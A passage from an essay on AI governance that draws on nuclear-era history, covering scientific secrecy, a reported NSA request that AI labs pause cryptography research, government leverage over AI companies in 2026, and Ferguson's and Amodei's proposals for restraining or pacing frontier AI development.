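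Michael Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reaches a compatible answer. He thinks a nuclear-style regime may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might need rules more like those for genetic engineering. Because costs fall quickly, the same ability could move from the first category to the second within a few years.

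### Secrets that scientists keep

Another way to slow the spread of a dangerous ability is to withhold the research behind it. Early in 1939 Szilard asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing work on chain reactions. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway. Its results suggested that a chain reaction was possible and helped draw the interest of several governments, including Germany's. In 1940 American journals began to withhold such papers. Katja Grace, whose 2015 study Hatz summarises, judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous, though he probably made later censorship easier.

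Withholding information can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped discussing fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had approved the report but later removed a reference to an unexpected fault in the reactors from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

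Secrecy did more harm inside the American government. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how Groves won arguments by implying he knew things his opponents did not. He thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need many years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, had written in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point. Truman believed Groves. In January 1946 war planners planned an attack that would need 196 atomic bombs, because nobody had told them the country had fewer than ten.

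In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their joint statement of 5 December said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

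Szilard needed physicists in several countries to keep quiet, and his effort failed because a single team would not. The NSA has to persuade only two companies, but their rivals are only months behind and might soon find the same weaknesses. For this reason, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research, though she favours careful disclosure.

Secrecy also does harm in cryptography that it did not do in 1939. Nobody could have altered uranium to prevent fission, so hiding the discovery from the public left no one less protected. People who rely on a weak cipher can replace it, but only if somebody tells them to. A short silence is sensible while operators replace the ciphers in the most important systems. A long one would mostly help whoever found the weakness next, and it would give a small team the kind of control over information that Groves misused.

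### Private laboratories, public powers

Groves could impose secrecy because the army ran the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government ownership of all American bomb material. Companies, however, own the strongest AI systems, so many critics doubt that governments could promise one another anything about AI.

Events in 2026 suggest that governments have more power over the companies than this implies. On 2 June Ferguson wrote that regulation was not one of the constraints on the American AI race, and mocked a new executive order that asked companies to submit models for voluntary review. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. By October a writer in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing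 requirement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

A government that can make a company withdraw a model can probably make it obey a treaty, but is less able to judge what the treaty should say. In 1946 the people who understood the bomb best worked for the state or had until recently, whereas officials now learn what AI can do largely from companies that would lose money if they had to stop work.

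### Détente and pacing

Ferguson thinks competition among the companies and between the superpowers is out of control, and he wants agreements to restrain both. The companies would agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The United States and China would agree to use their joint dominance of AI to keep Mythos-level models from everyone else.

Ferguson bases his case for urgency on the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. China lacked anything like Mythos in June 2026 and could not be sure that Washington would show Truman's restraint. Ferguson fears that Xi Jinping might therefore act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports to gain control of TSMC. The Soviet Union refused to discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China should want a deal sooner because being behind leaves it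 open to attack.

The Soviet Union was behind in 1946, and Stalin drew the opposite conclusion. China might do the same, especially if the agreement froze an American lead. In May Anthropic urged Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a Chinese official who read that would have good reason to distrust an American offer of détente. Ferguson also emphasizes Truman's self-restraint, but Truman had too few bombs to do much else. Ferguson's evidence that Xi might move soon is mostly his interpretation of how Marxist-Leninist leaders think.

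Ferguson's plan may already be out of date in one respect. A week after he published it, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Any agreement would have to cover abilities that nobody has yet released, and be updated as they spread. Taking advanced AI away from the public would also deprive many people of something they use every day. Ferguson compares the AI business with the illegal drug trade, which prohibition did not end.

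Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing development without a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

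David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress gives the charge some support. The bill, which Politico published in October, would have let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The November proposals are stricter, however, and a rule can benefit the public even if it also suits the company that suggested it.

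The harder objection is that an American law would not bind China. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would total six to nine months, and the American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023. The United States would lose less time than that, because researchers could keep working with existing models during each wait. Still, it could accept many such waits only if its lead were longer or China waited too. Lengthening the lead would require tighter chip controls, which would make China less likely to agree to wait.
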